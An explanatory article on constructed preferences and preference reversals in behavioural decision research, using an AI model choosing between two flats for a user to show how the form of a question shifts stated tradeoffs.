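# Eliciting a person's tradeoffs when preferences are formed at the moment of choice

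## What does it mean to form a preference while choosing?

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question or making a choice, rather than one they already had. The idea comes from behavioural decision research, the branch of psychology that studies how people judge and choose. It matters most when two of a person's goals conflict and someone else has to act on the answer.

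Suppose a user tells an AI assistant to find a flat that is cheap and close to work, but no flat on the market is both. The assistant narrows the options to an expensive flat near the office and a cheap one far away, and asks whether the rent or the commute matters more. The user says the commute. The assistant then asks how much extra rent the shorter commute would be worth, and the user names a sum well below the difference between the two rents. The first answer supports taking the near flat, but the second supports taking the far one. The user was sincere both times, and nothing about the flats changed between questions.

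The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines preferences as "subjective comparative evaluations", meaning that a particular person ranks one thing against another. An attribute is a feature that differs between the options and matters to the person, such as rent or commuting time. The user prefers the far flat on rent alone and the near flat on commuting time alone. Hausman's *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons* (2012) points out that when such partial rankings conflict, the person has to weigh them against each other to reach a total ranking. A tradeoff is how much of one attribute the person would give up for a stated gain in another. Elicitation is any procedure for getting a person to express a preference, whether by choosing, pricing, rating or matching (filling in a missing value so that two options become equally good).

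The weight of an attribute is the value of moving it from the worst to the best level under consideration, relative to the same move on the other attributes. Weights therefore depend on the options. If the two flats were five minutes apart, commuting time would carry little weight in this decision, however much the user hated trains. The user's two answers are consistent only if "the commute" was a remark about life in general and had little to do with these two flats. The case of interest is the one where the user did have these flats in mind, so that the two answers imply opposite orders of weight.

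### Two invariance principles

Economists and decision theorists usually represent a person's preferences with a utility function u, which gives each option a number so that the person prefers A to B exactly when u(A) is greater than u(B). Such a function exists only if the preferences are complete (the person can rank any two options, ties included) and transitive (if the person prefers A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C). It also depends on two requirements so basic that theorists have often assumed them without stating them.

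Description invariance requires that equivalent descriptions of the options yield the same preference. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, count two descriptions as equivalent if the person would, on reflection, see them as versions of the same problem. They cite a study in which respondents chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. Some read that 90 of 100 surgical patients live through the operation and its aftermath, and others read that 10 of 100 die, with the later survival figures converted in the same way. Radiation carries no risk of immediate death, and 18% of those who read about survival favoured it, compared with 44% of those who read about mortality. The framing effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients.

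Procedure invariance is the requirement that equivalent ways of asking yield the same order of preference. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, compares this to weighing. One can put two objects on a pan balance or weigh each separately on a sliding scale, and the same object will be heavier either way. Choosing between two flats is like using the balance and stating what each is worth is like using the scale, but these two ways of asking often produce different rankings. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, traced the best-known of these discrepancies mainly to failures of procedure invariance rather than to intransitive preferences.

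A utility function needs both principles because its only input is the option. The value u(near flat) therefore can't depend on the wording of the listing or the form of the question. If one answer implies that u(near flat) is greater than u(far flat) and another implies the reverse, no single utility function can fit both. Once researchers had seen preferences vary with the mode of response, they wrote a separate function for each procedure, as Weber and Johnson recount in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*. But the instruction "take the flat with the highest utility" is then incomplete, because somebody must first say which function to use.

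Theorists had accommodated earlier anomalies by relaxing other axioms, such as transitivity. Tversky and Kahneman argue that theorists cannot do the same with invariance, the requirement that preferences not depend on how the options are worded, because a theory without it would not count as a theory of rational choice. They conclude that no single theory can describe both how people should choose and how they do.

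### Three views of preference

Slovic opens his article with a passage from Tversky and Thaler (1990) that compares the possible views of preference to three baseball umpires. One says he calls the pitches as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

The umpire who calls them as he sees them represents the view that values are like body temperature. They exist, and people report them as well as they can, perhaps with a bias. On this view, the user in the flat example has a true price for the shorter commute, at least one of the two answers misreports it, and the remedy is a better way to measure it. The umpire who calls them as they are represents the view that people know their values as they know the multiplication table. A single question should then be enough, and conflicting answers are hard to explain except by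 carelessness or misunderstanding. The last umpire represents the view that people form their values in the course of answering. On this view, the user constructed an answer to each question, drawing on different considerations for importance than for money. Tversky and Thaler judged the evidence on reversals most compatible with this last view.

That evidence does tell heavily against the multiplication table. Against the thermometer it is weaker than the story suggests. Write the user's answer to a question of form q as

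answer = w + b(q) + error,

where w is the true weight and b(q) is a bias peculiar to that form of question. On the constructive view the equation is

answer = w(q) + error,

with a different weight for each form and no w behind them. Any set of answers that fits one equation also fits the other, because one can pick any number for w and call the remainder bias. What separates the two views is whether anything outside the answers could fix w, as a second thermometer can expose a faulty one. Slovic is careful on this point. When people price a gamble above what their choices imply, researchers speak of "overpricing", but the label does not make the choice the true preference and the price the distorted one.

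The constructive view also comes in stronger and weaker forms. Slovic quotes the psychologist David Krantz for a strong form, in which perhaps "there exists nothing to be maximized" and people both do and should act as problem solvers with many goals that share no common measure. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, describe a milder form, in which people work out specific preferences from more basic values. The flat-hunter may have disliked long commutes and wanted savings for years, but has no rate of exchange between the two. Weber and Johnson likewise hold that people neither build preferences from first principles each time nor carry them around unchanged. In their account, people query memory for past reactions, and what they recall depends partly on which query they make first.

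Part of the dispute is about what "constructed" means. In *Values and preferences*, Warren, McGraw and Van Boven (2011) distinguish two meanings. If a constructed preference is one that varies with context, then all preferences are constructed, because context affects nearly every part of judgment. If it is one that the person calculates while deciding, then construction is a matter of degree, and we can ask how much of it occurs in a given case. The second meaning is the useful one for the example of the flat.

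### Where people construct preferences and where they do not

Slovic expects people to construct preferences when options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes, cars and surgical treatments. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) argue in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* that people often lack well-defined preferences because their capacity for processing information is limited, so they construct them using whatever strategy suits the task. Choosing is harder when goals conflict, because the person then has to trade one goal off against another.

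Much of the instability in people's preferences disappears when they can see that a choice involves no tradeoff. Tversky and Kahneman gave people two simultaneous decisions about gambles, and 73% chose a pair that was worse in every outcome than another available pair. When the experimenters added up the outcomes, which made the better pair obvious, respondents always chose it. Similarly, someone comparing two flats can choose without weighting their attributes if one is cheaper, nearer and no worse in any other respect.

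Familiar tastes are the other exception. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) contrasts two parents shopping for a pushchair. The expectant father notices that some models are heavier than others, but he does not know whether weight is good because it adds stability or bad because it makes steering awkward, let alone how much it should count against price. The experienced mother has owned a heavy pushchair and now considers only light ones. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that the experienced buyer fits the economists' view that preferences already exist, while the newcomer fits the view that they are constructed. A flat-hunter who has spent years commuting on a slow train is closer to the mother. Someone moving to an unfamiliar city for a first job knows that a shorter commute is better, but may not know how much it is worth to them.

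Some researchers think the constructive view has been oversold. The commentary *The Synthesis of Preference* discusses one of them, Itamar Simonson, who contrasts "inherent" preferences with constructed ones. He argues that many demonstrations of constructed preference could result from experimenters' methods combined with people's difficulty in judging absolute values. In the flat example, a sum of money for a shorter commute is such a value. The user may be bad at naming that sum and still have a fairly firm view of which flat to live in.

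### Error, lack of opinion and new information

Unsteady answers alone do not show that someone is constructing a preference, because random error also produces them. Random error scatters answers around one value, so averaging repeated answers reduces it. Construction shifts answers in a predictable direction when the question changes, which is why Tversky and Kahneman call the departures they review too systematic to dismiss as random error. The flat-hunter might name a small sum each of the ten times the assistant asks for one, yet say "the commute" each of the ten times it asks which matters more. Averaging the answers to either form of question leaves this conflict in place, and averaging across both gives a result that depends on how many questions of each form the assistant asked.

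It is harder to tell a constructed preference from having no opinion at all. Survey researchers use the term "non-attitudes" for answers people give to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for non-attitudes in the ratings that developers use to train language models on human feedback. In one dataset, they found 44 cases in which the same person had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater gave an exchange consisting of "Hello" and a polite reply scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues class the first case as a non-attitude, because the greeting offers nothing to have a preference about, and the second as a constructed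 preference, because the answer could fairly be seen as balanced or evasive. They classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

The sorting depends on reading the content, because the scores alone look much alike, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the two classes overlap strongly. The distinction still matters in practice, because a constructed answer carries partial information about what the person takes into account, while a non-attitude carries none. For example, someone looking for a flat can weigh rent against commuting time. If the assistant asked the same user to rate the typeface on the building's doorbells, it would also get a number, but it should ignore that number.

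People also change their minds because they learn something. A user who switches to the near flat after hearing that the railway line to the far one will close for a year has violated neither invariance principle, because the options are not what the user thought they were. Learning is harder to distinguish from a violation when the question itself conveys information. Weber and Johnson cite work by McKenzie and colleagues suggesting that logically equivalent phrasings, such as a glass half full and a glass half empty, can convey different information to a listener. An assistant that asks "Would you pay a fifth more to be near work?" may lead the user to infer that a fifth is the going rate. By Tversky and Kahneman's criterion, a difference between the answers to two questions does not count as learning if the user, on reflection, would regard the questions as the same problem.

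### Ask, infer or defer

An assistant that faces an unresolved tradeoff can ask, infer or defer. It can ask by putting a question or showing options, then act on the reply. It can infer by settling the tradeoff itself from what it knows of the person, then act on that. Or it can defer, leaving the tradeoff unsettled by postponing the choice or handing it back with the options laid out. If the user already had a fixed weight, the assistant could decide among these by considering whether a question is worth the interruption, how good its evidence is, and how long the flats will stay on the market. Kanwal and Tran (2026) observe in *Constructive Alignment* that most work on aligning AI with human wishes treats preferences this way, as fixed targets to infer and optimise. Without a settled weight, each approach has a further difficulty.

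A person's answer depends partly on how the question is asked. An assistant that asks only about importance will rent the near flat, while one that asks only for a sum will rent the far one, though both consulted the user. Questions may also affect later behavior. Weber and Johnson describe research in which asking people once whether they intended to buy a personal computer raised actual purchases by about a third over the following months. Kanwal and Tran therefore call elicitation an intervention in how preferences form. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare measuring preferences to architecture, because it builds a set of values. Others had compared it to archaeology, which uncovers values already there. If Payne and his colleagues are right, the assistant needs standards for helping people form preferences well, as well as for accurately identifying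 the ones they already have.

Inferring a user's preference is difficult because the preference may not be settled yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in a person's preferences by how they can be filled. Some gaps have exactly one resolution, which the person would reach with more knowledge or reflection, so an assistant can be right or wrong about it. Other gaps have several possible resolutions, and which one the person would reach is undetermined. An assistant that fills such a gap is making the decision for the user, even if it describes the result as a prediction. Past behaviour is of limited help because earlier choices also depended on the procedures used to make them. A user who found their last three flats on a website that sorted them by rent may look more frugal than if they had used a site with a map.

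Deferring to the user seems the most respectful course, and it does leave the decision with the person whose life it affects. But it assumes that the user will reach a settled view with time, or can form one from the options as the assistant presents them. That presentation can tilt a choice the assistant meant to leave open, for example by putting rent in the left-hand column or giving commuting time per year instead of per day. Sometimes no settled view is possible because the person cannot compare the advantages on a common scale, and deferring then returns the question they had hoped to hand over. Meanwhile, someone else may rent the nearer flat, which decides the matter before anyone has weighed the options.

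## How far do people's tradeoffs move when the question changes?

The user in the flat example favoured the near flat when the assistant asked about importance and the far flat when it asked for a sum of money. Psychologists call this a preference reversal, meaning that a person's ranking of two options flips when an equivalent procedure is used to elicit it. They first produced reversals on demand with gambles, because a gamble has only a few attributes (the chances and the amounts) and an experimenter can set each one exactly.

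### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired safer bets with long shots of nearly the same expected value, meaning the average result over many plays. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The expected values were $3.95 and $3.94.

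In their first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between the safer bet and the long shot in each pair, with no money at stake. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it. Yet 127 of the 173 put the higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Only 29 ever made the opposite reversal. The students also had clear preferences between the bets. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and their ratings for choices of the safer bet averaged 3.10 when they later reversed and 3.06 when they did not.

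Careless answers also produce inconsistencies, so Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what carelessness alone would predict. Let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the safer bet, r the chance of misreporting that preference when choosing, and s the chance of misreporting it when pricing. The share of answers that combine choosing the safer bet with a higher price for the long shot is then

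b = p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s),

and the share with the opposite reversal is

c = pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)s.

If a and d are the shares of consistent answers favouring the safer bet and the long shot, the equations give

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

The left side can never exceed 0.25, but it was about 0.29 in the first experiment and also exceeded the limit in the other two. The value of p that comes closest to fitting is one half, which would require b and c to be equal, but in the first experiment b was 42.5% and c was 3.1%. Simple carelessness therefore cannot account for the results. More complicated kinds of error remain possible, because the model assumes that people err equally often whichever bet they prefer.

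The size of the effect depended on which price the experimenters asked for. When 66 students stated the most they would pay to play a bet, they reversed less often than students did in the experiment that asked for the least they would accept for it. Selling prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 above expected value, whereas buying prices averaged 4 cents below it. The two experiments used different bets, so the comparison is rough. Even with buying prices, 46 of the 66 students reversed more often in the predicted direction than in the opposite one.

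In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money, answered each question three times, and heard their earlier answers before giving a final one. Eleven still reversed at least once. The experimenter then interviewed 11 of the 14 students and pressed them to remove the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed one only when he showed them how he could exploit the inconsistency. He would sell them the long shot at their own high price, swap it for the safer bet they said they preferred, buy that back at their own lower price, and start again. The other two kept their answers and insisted that these reflected how they felt about the bets.

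### The casino

In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) ran the experiment on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer conducted it with a computer and a roulette wheel. Over ten weeks, 44 people completed 53 games. Seven were dealers in the city, and the others included a mathematician, a sheep rancher and an Air Force pilot. They played with their own money, mostly at 5 or 10 cents a chip, and one player lost $82.75.

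Players first chose between the bets in each pair and played their choices. Later they saw each bet alone and named a selling price. The dealer then spun the wheel to generate an offer. If the offer was at least the player's price, the player sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, the player had to play it. Because the stated price determined only whether the bet was sold, not the amount paid, exaggerating it could only hurt the player.

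Players chose the safer of two favourable bets 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they later put a higher price on the long shot. The 87% in Slovic's later review is the rate for a single pair of bets, in which the safer bet offered 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and the long shot 2 chances in 12 of winning 79.

| Experiment | Chose the safer bet, then priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, then priced the safer bet higher |
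|---|---|---|
| Students, imaginary selling prices | 83% | 6% |
| Students, imaginary buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| Students, selling prices for real money | 56% | 11% |
| Casino players, favourable bets | 81% | 10% |

The casino game also included unfavourable bets, which help to rule out the possibility that players asked high prices for long shots because they enjoyed playing them, or because sellers habitually ask for too much. With an unfavourable bet, either habit would lead players to offer less to be rid of it, which works against a reversal. But players chose the bet with a small risk of a large loss 112 times, and in 85 of those cases (76%) they later offered to pay more to be rid of it than of the other bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic had to leave out 182 of the 530 unfavourable pairs, mainly because players gave one bet a positive price and the other a negative one, so the figure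 for favourable bets is more reliable.

### Economists try to make it disappear

Reversals threatened economic theories of choice. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott responded with experiments that were, in a phrase Slovic quotes, "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed 13 possible reasons to dismiss the effect. Participants might have lacked a financial reason to think hard, wanted to say they were indifferent when the form did not allow it, or treated the pricing task as a negotiation. They might also have behaved oddly because they knew that psychologists were running the study. The reversals persisted after Grether and Plott strengthened the incentives, allowed ties, checked for bargaining and had economists run the sessions.

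Other economists then tried to eliminate the reversals with stronger incentives. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel raised the face value of the payoffs and made one bet in each pair worth more on average than the other, but a substantial proportion of reversals remained. Reilly put the money on a desk in front of each participant and increased the possible losses. He found somewhat fewer reversals than Grether and Plott, but enough to concede that the effect was real. Researchers eventually eliminated it in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but a person choosing a flat gets little of any of these.

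### Circular preferences or unequal procedures?

A preference reversal can occur because a person's preferences are intransitive or because they value bets differently when pricing them than when choosing between them. Suppose a person chooses H, a bet with a high probability of winning, over L, a long shot, but states a higher price for L, C(L), than for H, C(H). If procedure invariance holds, each price is worth exactly as much to the person as the bet itself. Then C(H) is as good as H, H is better than L, L is as good as C(L), and C(L) is better than C(H) because it is more money. These preferences form a cycle, so they are intransitive. If the prices do not match the bets in this way, the person's preferences may be transitive. The choice and the two prices alone are not enough to tell which cause produced the reversal.

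Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated these possibilities in their 1990 experiment by adding a sure sum of money, X. Participants chose between the two bets and also between X and each bet, and the researchers analyzed reversals in which X lay between the two stated prices. In a pair of bets from Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, H is an 8 in 9 chance of winning $4 and L is a 1 in 9 chance of winning $40. Suppose X is $4 and someone chooses H over L but prices H at $3 and L at $6. By their own prices, they should take $4 over H, and L over $4.

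| H or $4? | L or $4? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | L | Both choices fit the prices, so the preferences are circular: L over $4, $4 over H, H over L |
| $4 | $4 | The person overpriced L, asking $6 for a bet they would give up for $4 |
| H | L | The person underpriced H, asking $3 for a bet they would not give up for $4 |
| H | $4 | The person overpriced L and underpriced H |

In the experiment, 45% of responses showed the standard reversal and 4% showed the opposite one. Real payoffs made almost no difference. Of the reversals that the researchers could test in this way, 10% were intransitive and 90% were failures of procedure invariance. In nearly two-thirds, people overpriced only the long shot, relative to their own choices. On these figures, dropping transitivity from the theory of choice, as some theorists did in the 1980s to explain reversals, would account for about a tenth of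 them.

The same researchers found that reversals did not depend on risk. They asked people to choose between delayed payments, such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, and to name the smallest immediate payment that would be as good as each. People chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but priced the later one higher 75% of the time, and more than half of the responses were reversals. Most reversals again came from overpricing the option with the larger sum.

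### Road deaths and clean air

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) asked people to choose between two road safety programmes that Israel's transport ministry was considering. About 600 people died on the country's roads each year. One programme would reduce deaths to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million, and the other would reduce them to 570 at a cost of $12 million. Slovic reports that 67% of respondents chose the programme that saved more lives.

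The researchers gave other groups a matching task, leaving out one of the four numbers for them to fill in. The number each person gave implies a choice. Someone who wrote that the programme that saved more lives would be as good as its rival at $40 million would presumably reject it at $55 million. By that reasoning, only 4% favoured the programme that saved more lives.

The more effective programme saved 70 more lives for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per additional life. Most people who chose between the programmes accepted that price, while nearly everyone who filled in a number gave one that implied a lower price. Different people answered the two forms of question, so the experiment does not show that any individual was inconsistent. But the gap of 63 percentage points is much too large to be explained by differences between the groups.

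Irwin, Slovic, Lichtenstein and McClelland (1993) had the same people choose between better air quality and an upgraded computer, then state what each improvement was worth to them in cash. In 41% of cases, people chose the clean air but put a higher value on the computer. The researchers had predicted this pattern. They expected the attribute people consider more important to count for more in choice (the prominence effect), and computers to bring familiar prices to mind.

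We can't tell from either problem which answer better reflects what people want. The difficulty for the flat-hunter is that both kinds of question are natural to ask. "Which would you rather live in?" is a choice, and "At what rent would the near flat be just as good?" is matching.

### Seeing options together or one at a time

People can also reverse their ranking when the form of the answer stays the same. In a 1996 study, Christopher Hsee, a behavioural scientist, asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered an average of $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller. Those who saw only one offered an average of $20 for the larger and $24 for the smaller.

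Hsee's explanation was that people can judge a dictionary's torn cover on its own, but find it hard to tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they have something to compare it with. Someone looking for a flat both compares flats and judges them one at a time within the same week. In a list of search results, a 40-minute commute appears next to a 15-minute one. At a viewing, they see only one flat, and its damp patch or good light is easier to judge than the length of its commute.

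### When context moves choices but not prices

People's preferences differ across procedures, but some procedures may be steadier than others. In *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences*, Lee, Mazar and Morewedge (2026) compared choices with stated prices in 22 studies while changing a feature of the context that should not have mattered. One experiment varied whether people were gaining or giving something up. Business students considered two lottery tickets, one with a 50% chance of winning $50 and the other with an 80% chance of winning $150 and a 20% chance of losing $10. When they chose which ticket to take, 89% preferred the one with the larger prize. When they imagined owning both and chose which to give up, only 55% kept it. But when they set prices, 91% of buyers and 92% of sellers valued the larger-prize ticket more highly. An online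 version with small real stakes gave nearly the same pattern.

In another experiment, close to the flat example, some 400 Americans imagined moving alone into one of two flats. One was 475 square feet and a 5-minute walk from work, and the other was 650 square feet and 15 minutes away. Some participants also saw a third flat, slightly larger than the second but 35 minutes from work. This was a decoy, an inferior option that makes a similar one look good. Among people who rated how likely they were to choose each flat, the decoy raised the share favouring the 650-square-foot flat over the smaller one from 52% to 73%. Among people who stated the highest rent they would pay, the share was 81% without the decoy and 77% with it, a difference small enough to be chance.

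Lee and colleagues think that asking people for a price makes them recall what similar things cost, and that these comparisons weaken the influence of whatever else is on the page. If so, asking for prices should stop protecting against the decoy when market prices give no guidance. They tested this by replacing floor area, which strongly affects rents, with distance to a supermarket, which does not. The decoy then raised the share preferring the flat it resembled from 48% to 64% when people chose and from 47% to 61% when they gave prices. The second increase fell just short of conventional statistical significance, but there was no sign that the decoy affected prices less than choices.

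Prices held steady against the decoy partly because people were reporting what the market charges, so the result doesn't mean that an assistant should ask for sums of money. In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues told British participants that rents in an unfamiliar American city averaged either $1.50 or $3 per square foot. The median rent they would pay for the 475-square-foot flat was $712.50 in the cheaper market and $1,425 in the more expensive one, exactly the floor area multiplied by the quoted rate. A market rent is a poor guide to what a particular tenant would give up for a short walk to work. Lee and colleagues did find in another study that people's own prices were lower than their estimates of the market rent, so the two are not identical.

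The difference between choosing a flat and stating a rent is more troubling for the flat-hunter than the decoy is. With only two flats available, about half of the people choosing favoured the larger, more distant one, compared with four-fifths of those stating a rent. A landlord charges the same rent wherever the tenant works, so people can learn the price of space from the market, but not what their own commute is worth. Asking what a flat is worth may therefore lead people to give too little thought to the commute, as the user in the flat example may have done when naming a sum.

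### What has replicated

Tversky wrote in 1990 that researchers had reproduced the basic reversal between choosing and pricing in numerous studies, with real incentives and several changes in procedure. In one such study, which included the pair of bets used above to illustrate the sure sum, 71% of participants chose the safer bet of that pair and 67% priced the long shot higher, so at least 38% did both.

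The evidence for context and wording effects is more mixed. Lee and colleagues cite failed replications of the decoy effect and of the difference between choosing an option and giving one up. They found both effects in their own choice experiments, and suggest that some replications failed because the researchers elicited preferences differently. That is a plausible hypothesis, but someone would have to rerun those studies to test it.

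They also repeated a classic framing problem with 203 online participants. A disease threatens 600 people, and the respondent chooses between a programme with a certain result and a risky one that might save everyone or no one. Half of the participants read how many people each programme would save, and the other half read how many would die. Of those who read about lives saved, 29% preferred the risky programme, compared with 63% of those who read about deaths. Half of the participants gave their preference as the share of its budget a government should be willing to spend on each programme, and the wording affected these answers about as much as it affected choices. Lee and colleagues had expected this, because lives and probabilities have no market price.

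A clearer failure comes from decision by sampling, the theory that people value an amount by its rank among other amounts they have in mind. Earlier experiments seemed to show that changing those ranks could change people's preferences between gambles. *A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model and Rank-Order Effect* corrected weaknesses in the earlier method and found strong evidence against that prediction. So even if one feature of a question shifts preferences, another may not, however plausible the mechanism.

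### From reversal rates to everyday decisions

The published rates look so high partly because of how researchers count. The 81% from the casino is a share of only the occasions on which players chose the safer bet. Across all 484 favourable pairs in the analysis, players made the predicted reversal in 185, or 38%, which is the figure to compare with the 45% in the experiment with the sure sum. A rate of 38% is still a great deal of inconsistency, but the 81% does not mean that four in five decisions would change under another question.

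Experimenters also choose options that make reversals likely. In their study of 49 pairs of bets, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that students tended to choose the safer bet when the long shot carried the bigger loss, and to price the long shot higher when its prize was many times larger. A pair with both features produced reversals in 40 of 66 students. Nobody designs pairs of flats to produce reversals, but a search that filters out the obviously worse flats tends to leave options that are hard to choose between.

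A reversal is also a poor measure of how far the tradeoff moved. Suppose the near flat costs £200 a month more and saves 20 minutes on each journey, so it is the better choice for anyone who values each of those minutes at more than £10 a month. If the user's choices imply £12 a minute and their stated sums imply £7, the near flat is better at the first value and the far flat at the second. But if the difference in rent were £100, the near flat would be better at both values, and if it were £300, the far flat would be, so the same shift would go unnoticed. The percentage of people who reverse therefore depends on how close the options are in value as well as on how unstable people's tradeoffs are.

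We also can't assume that a percentage measured with abstract bets holds for decisions about housing or health. The preregistered test of decision by sampling found that people valued formally identical gambles differently depending on whether the description evoked a real-life setting. In three studies by Carlson and Bond (2006), people who had looked over the range of attribute levels before choosing were less susceptible to framing and decoys. A fourth study found similar results when people wrote their own lists of levels. A user who has spent a week reading listings may therefore be harder to sway than one who sees two flats on the first evening and has to pick.

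## Why do the tradeoffs move, and do they settle with experience?

Most reversals between choosing and pricing happen because people price the long shot higher than their choices imply. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman explained this with a contingent weighting model, in which an attribute's weight depends on the task. In *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, Slovic, Griffin and Tversky describe the model and test the psychology behind it.

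Take a bet that pays X with probability P and otherwise pays nothing. In the model, a person choosing between two bets takes the one with the higher value of

log P + a log X,

while a person pricing them puts the higher price on the one with the higher value of

log P + b log X.

The exponents a and b express how much the prize counts relative to the chance of winning it, with a applying to choices and b to prices. If they were equal, choices and prices would always agree. But the researchers expected b to be greater than a, because prices and prizes are both sums of money. This expectation follows from the scale compatibility hypothesis, the hypothesis that an attribute counts for more when people answer in the same units as that attribute.

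Suppose the safer bet is a 28/36 chance of $10 and the long shot is a 3/36 chance of $100. The long shot's prize is 10 times as large, but the safer bet is 9.3 times as likely to pay out. The two bets tie when the exponent is

log(28/3) / log(100/10) ≈ 0.97.

The safer bet ranks higher below that value and the long shot ranks higher above it, so someone with a = 0.8 and b = 1.1 chooses the safer bet but puts a higher price on the long shot.

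A sure sum is a bet with P = 1, so the same formulas give the sure sum worth as much as each bet. That sum is X × P^(1/a) when the person chooses and X × P^(1/b) when the person names a price.

| Bet | Worth when choosing (a = 0.8) | Price (b = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 28/36 chance of $10 | $7.30 | $7.96 |
| 3/36 chance of $100 | $4.48 | $10.45 |

In the model, switching from choosing between the bets to pricing them raises the value of the safer bet by 9% but more than doubles that of the long shot. When the probability of winning, P, is close to 1, raising it to a different power hardly changes it, so nearly all the overpricing in the model occurs on long shots.

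The researchers estimated the exponents by using the fact that each pair of bets has an exponent at which the two are equally attractive. Anyone who takes the safer bet in the pair above has an a below 0.97, and 18 such pairs narrow the range. For each person, the researchers picked the a that conflicted least with the choices and the b that conflicted least with the order of the prices. For 87% of the 179 participants, b was larger than a.

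### Units and importance

A larger exponent for prices describes the reversals but does not show that the units cause them. To test this, Slovic and colleagues gave 248 students three pairs of bets for money and three for prizes such as cinema passes or a trip to Hawaii instead of money. The students chose the safer bet about equally often in both sets (63% and 66%), but reversals fell from 41% with money to 24% with the other prizes. Some reversals were bound to remain, since people can put a rough price on a trip to Hawaii.

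The effect also appears when people make forecasts and have no preference to express. In another of the experiments, 77 students predicted the market value of large companies from two clues, the previous year's value in dollars and the company's rank by profits. Half answered in dollars and half in ranks. Where the clues conflicted, the students answering in dollars put the company with the higher dollar value ahead 72% of the time, compared with 39% for those answering in ranks. A $75 prize for accuracy gave the students a reason to use both clues well.

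People usually price options one at a time but choose between them side by side, and that difference might have caused the reversals instead. Slovic and colleagues tested this with the delayed payments from the earlier experiments. When people rated each payment's attractiveness from 0 to 20, still one at a time, only 11% of response patterns were reversals, compared with 52% when they named a price.

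Scale compatibility could not explain everything, however. When 200 students did a matching task with pairs of bets, their answers favoured the safer bet 73% of the time if the missing number was a probability and 49% if it was a payoff, as the hypothesis predicts. Choosing requires no number, so choices should have fallen between these figures, but 76% favoured the safer bet. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the prominence effect, which favours the more important attribute in choice, also influenced the choices. This explanation requires probability to be the more important attribute of a bet, which they had seen no reason to assume before these results. It is therefore less secure than if they had predicted the results in advance.

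*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* tested prominence with options that involve no gamble, described by attributes such as price and quality. People favoured the option that was better on the more important attribute more often when they chose than when they matched or stated a money equivalent. The paper suggests that people tend to answer a qualitative question with a qualitative strategy, such as taking whatever is best on the most important attribute, and a quantitative question by working out rates of exchange. In these riskless decisions, prominence was much stronger than scale compatibility. Ratings fell between choices and matching, whereas ratings of the delayed payments had agreed with choices almost exactly, so we can't predict from either result how ratings will behave in general.

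Both effects would shift the flat-hunter's answers in the observed direction. Prominence would give the commute more weight when they choose, if the commute is the more important attribute, and scale compatibility would give rent more weight when they name a sum. One could separate the effects by asking how long the far flat's commute would have to be for the two flats to be equally good. Scale compatibility would then give the commute more weight, because the answer is a length of time, while prominence would still be weak because the task is matching.

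A rival explanation is that the tradeoffs depend on the person's goal. According to *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences*, the prominent attribute gets more weight in tasks that aim to tell options apart than in tasks that aim to make them equal. In choice-based matching, someone makes a series of choices that close in on a point of indifference. An explanation based on strategies would group this method with choice, because each answer is a qualitative choice, while one based on goals would group it with matching, because the aim is to equate the options. Three studies, which covered this method among others, supported the explanation based on goals.

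### What people recall and where they look

Weber and Johnson propose that people arrive at an answer by searching memory for reasons on one side of the question and then the other, and that the task sets the order. People start with good points when picking an option and with bad points when rejecting one. A homeowner setting a selling price thinks first of what is good about the house, while a buyer may start with the drawbacks. The order matters because recalling some items makes competing items temporarily harder to recall, an effect called interference. Hearing an old telephone number, for example, can make it harder to remember a new one.

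If sellers recall a bet's attractions first, that could explain a gap that scale compatibility alone cannot. The students Lichtenstein and Slovic tested set selling prices for long shots well above expected value but buying prices close to it, even though both prices are sums of money.

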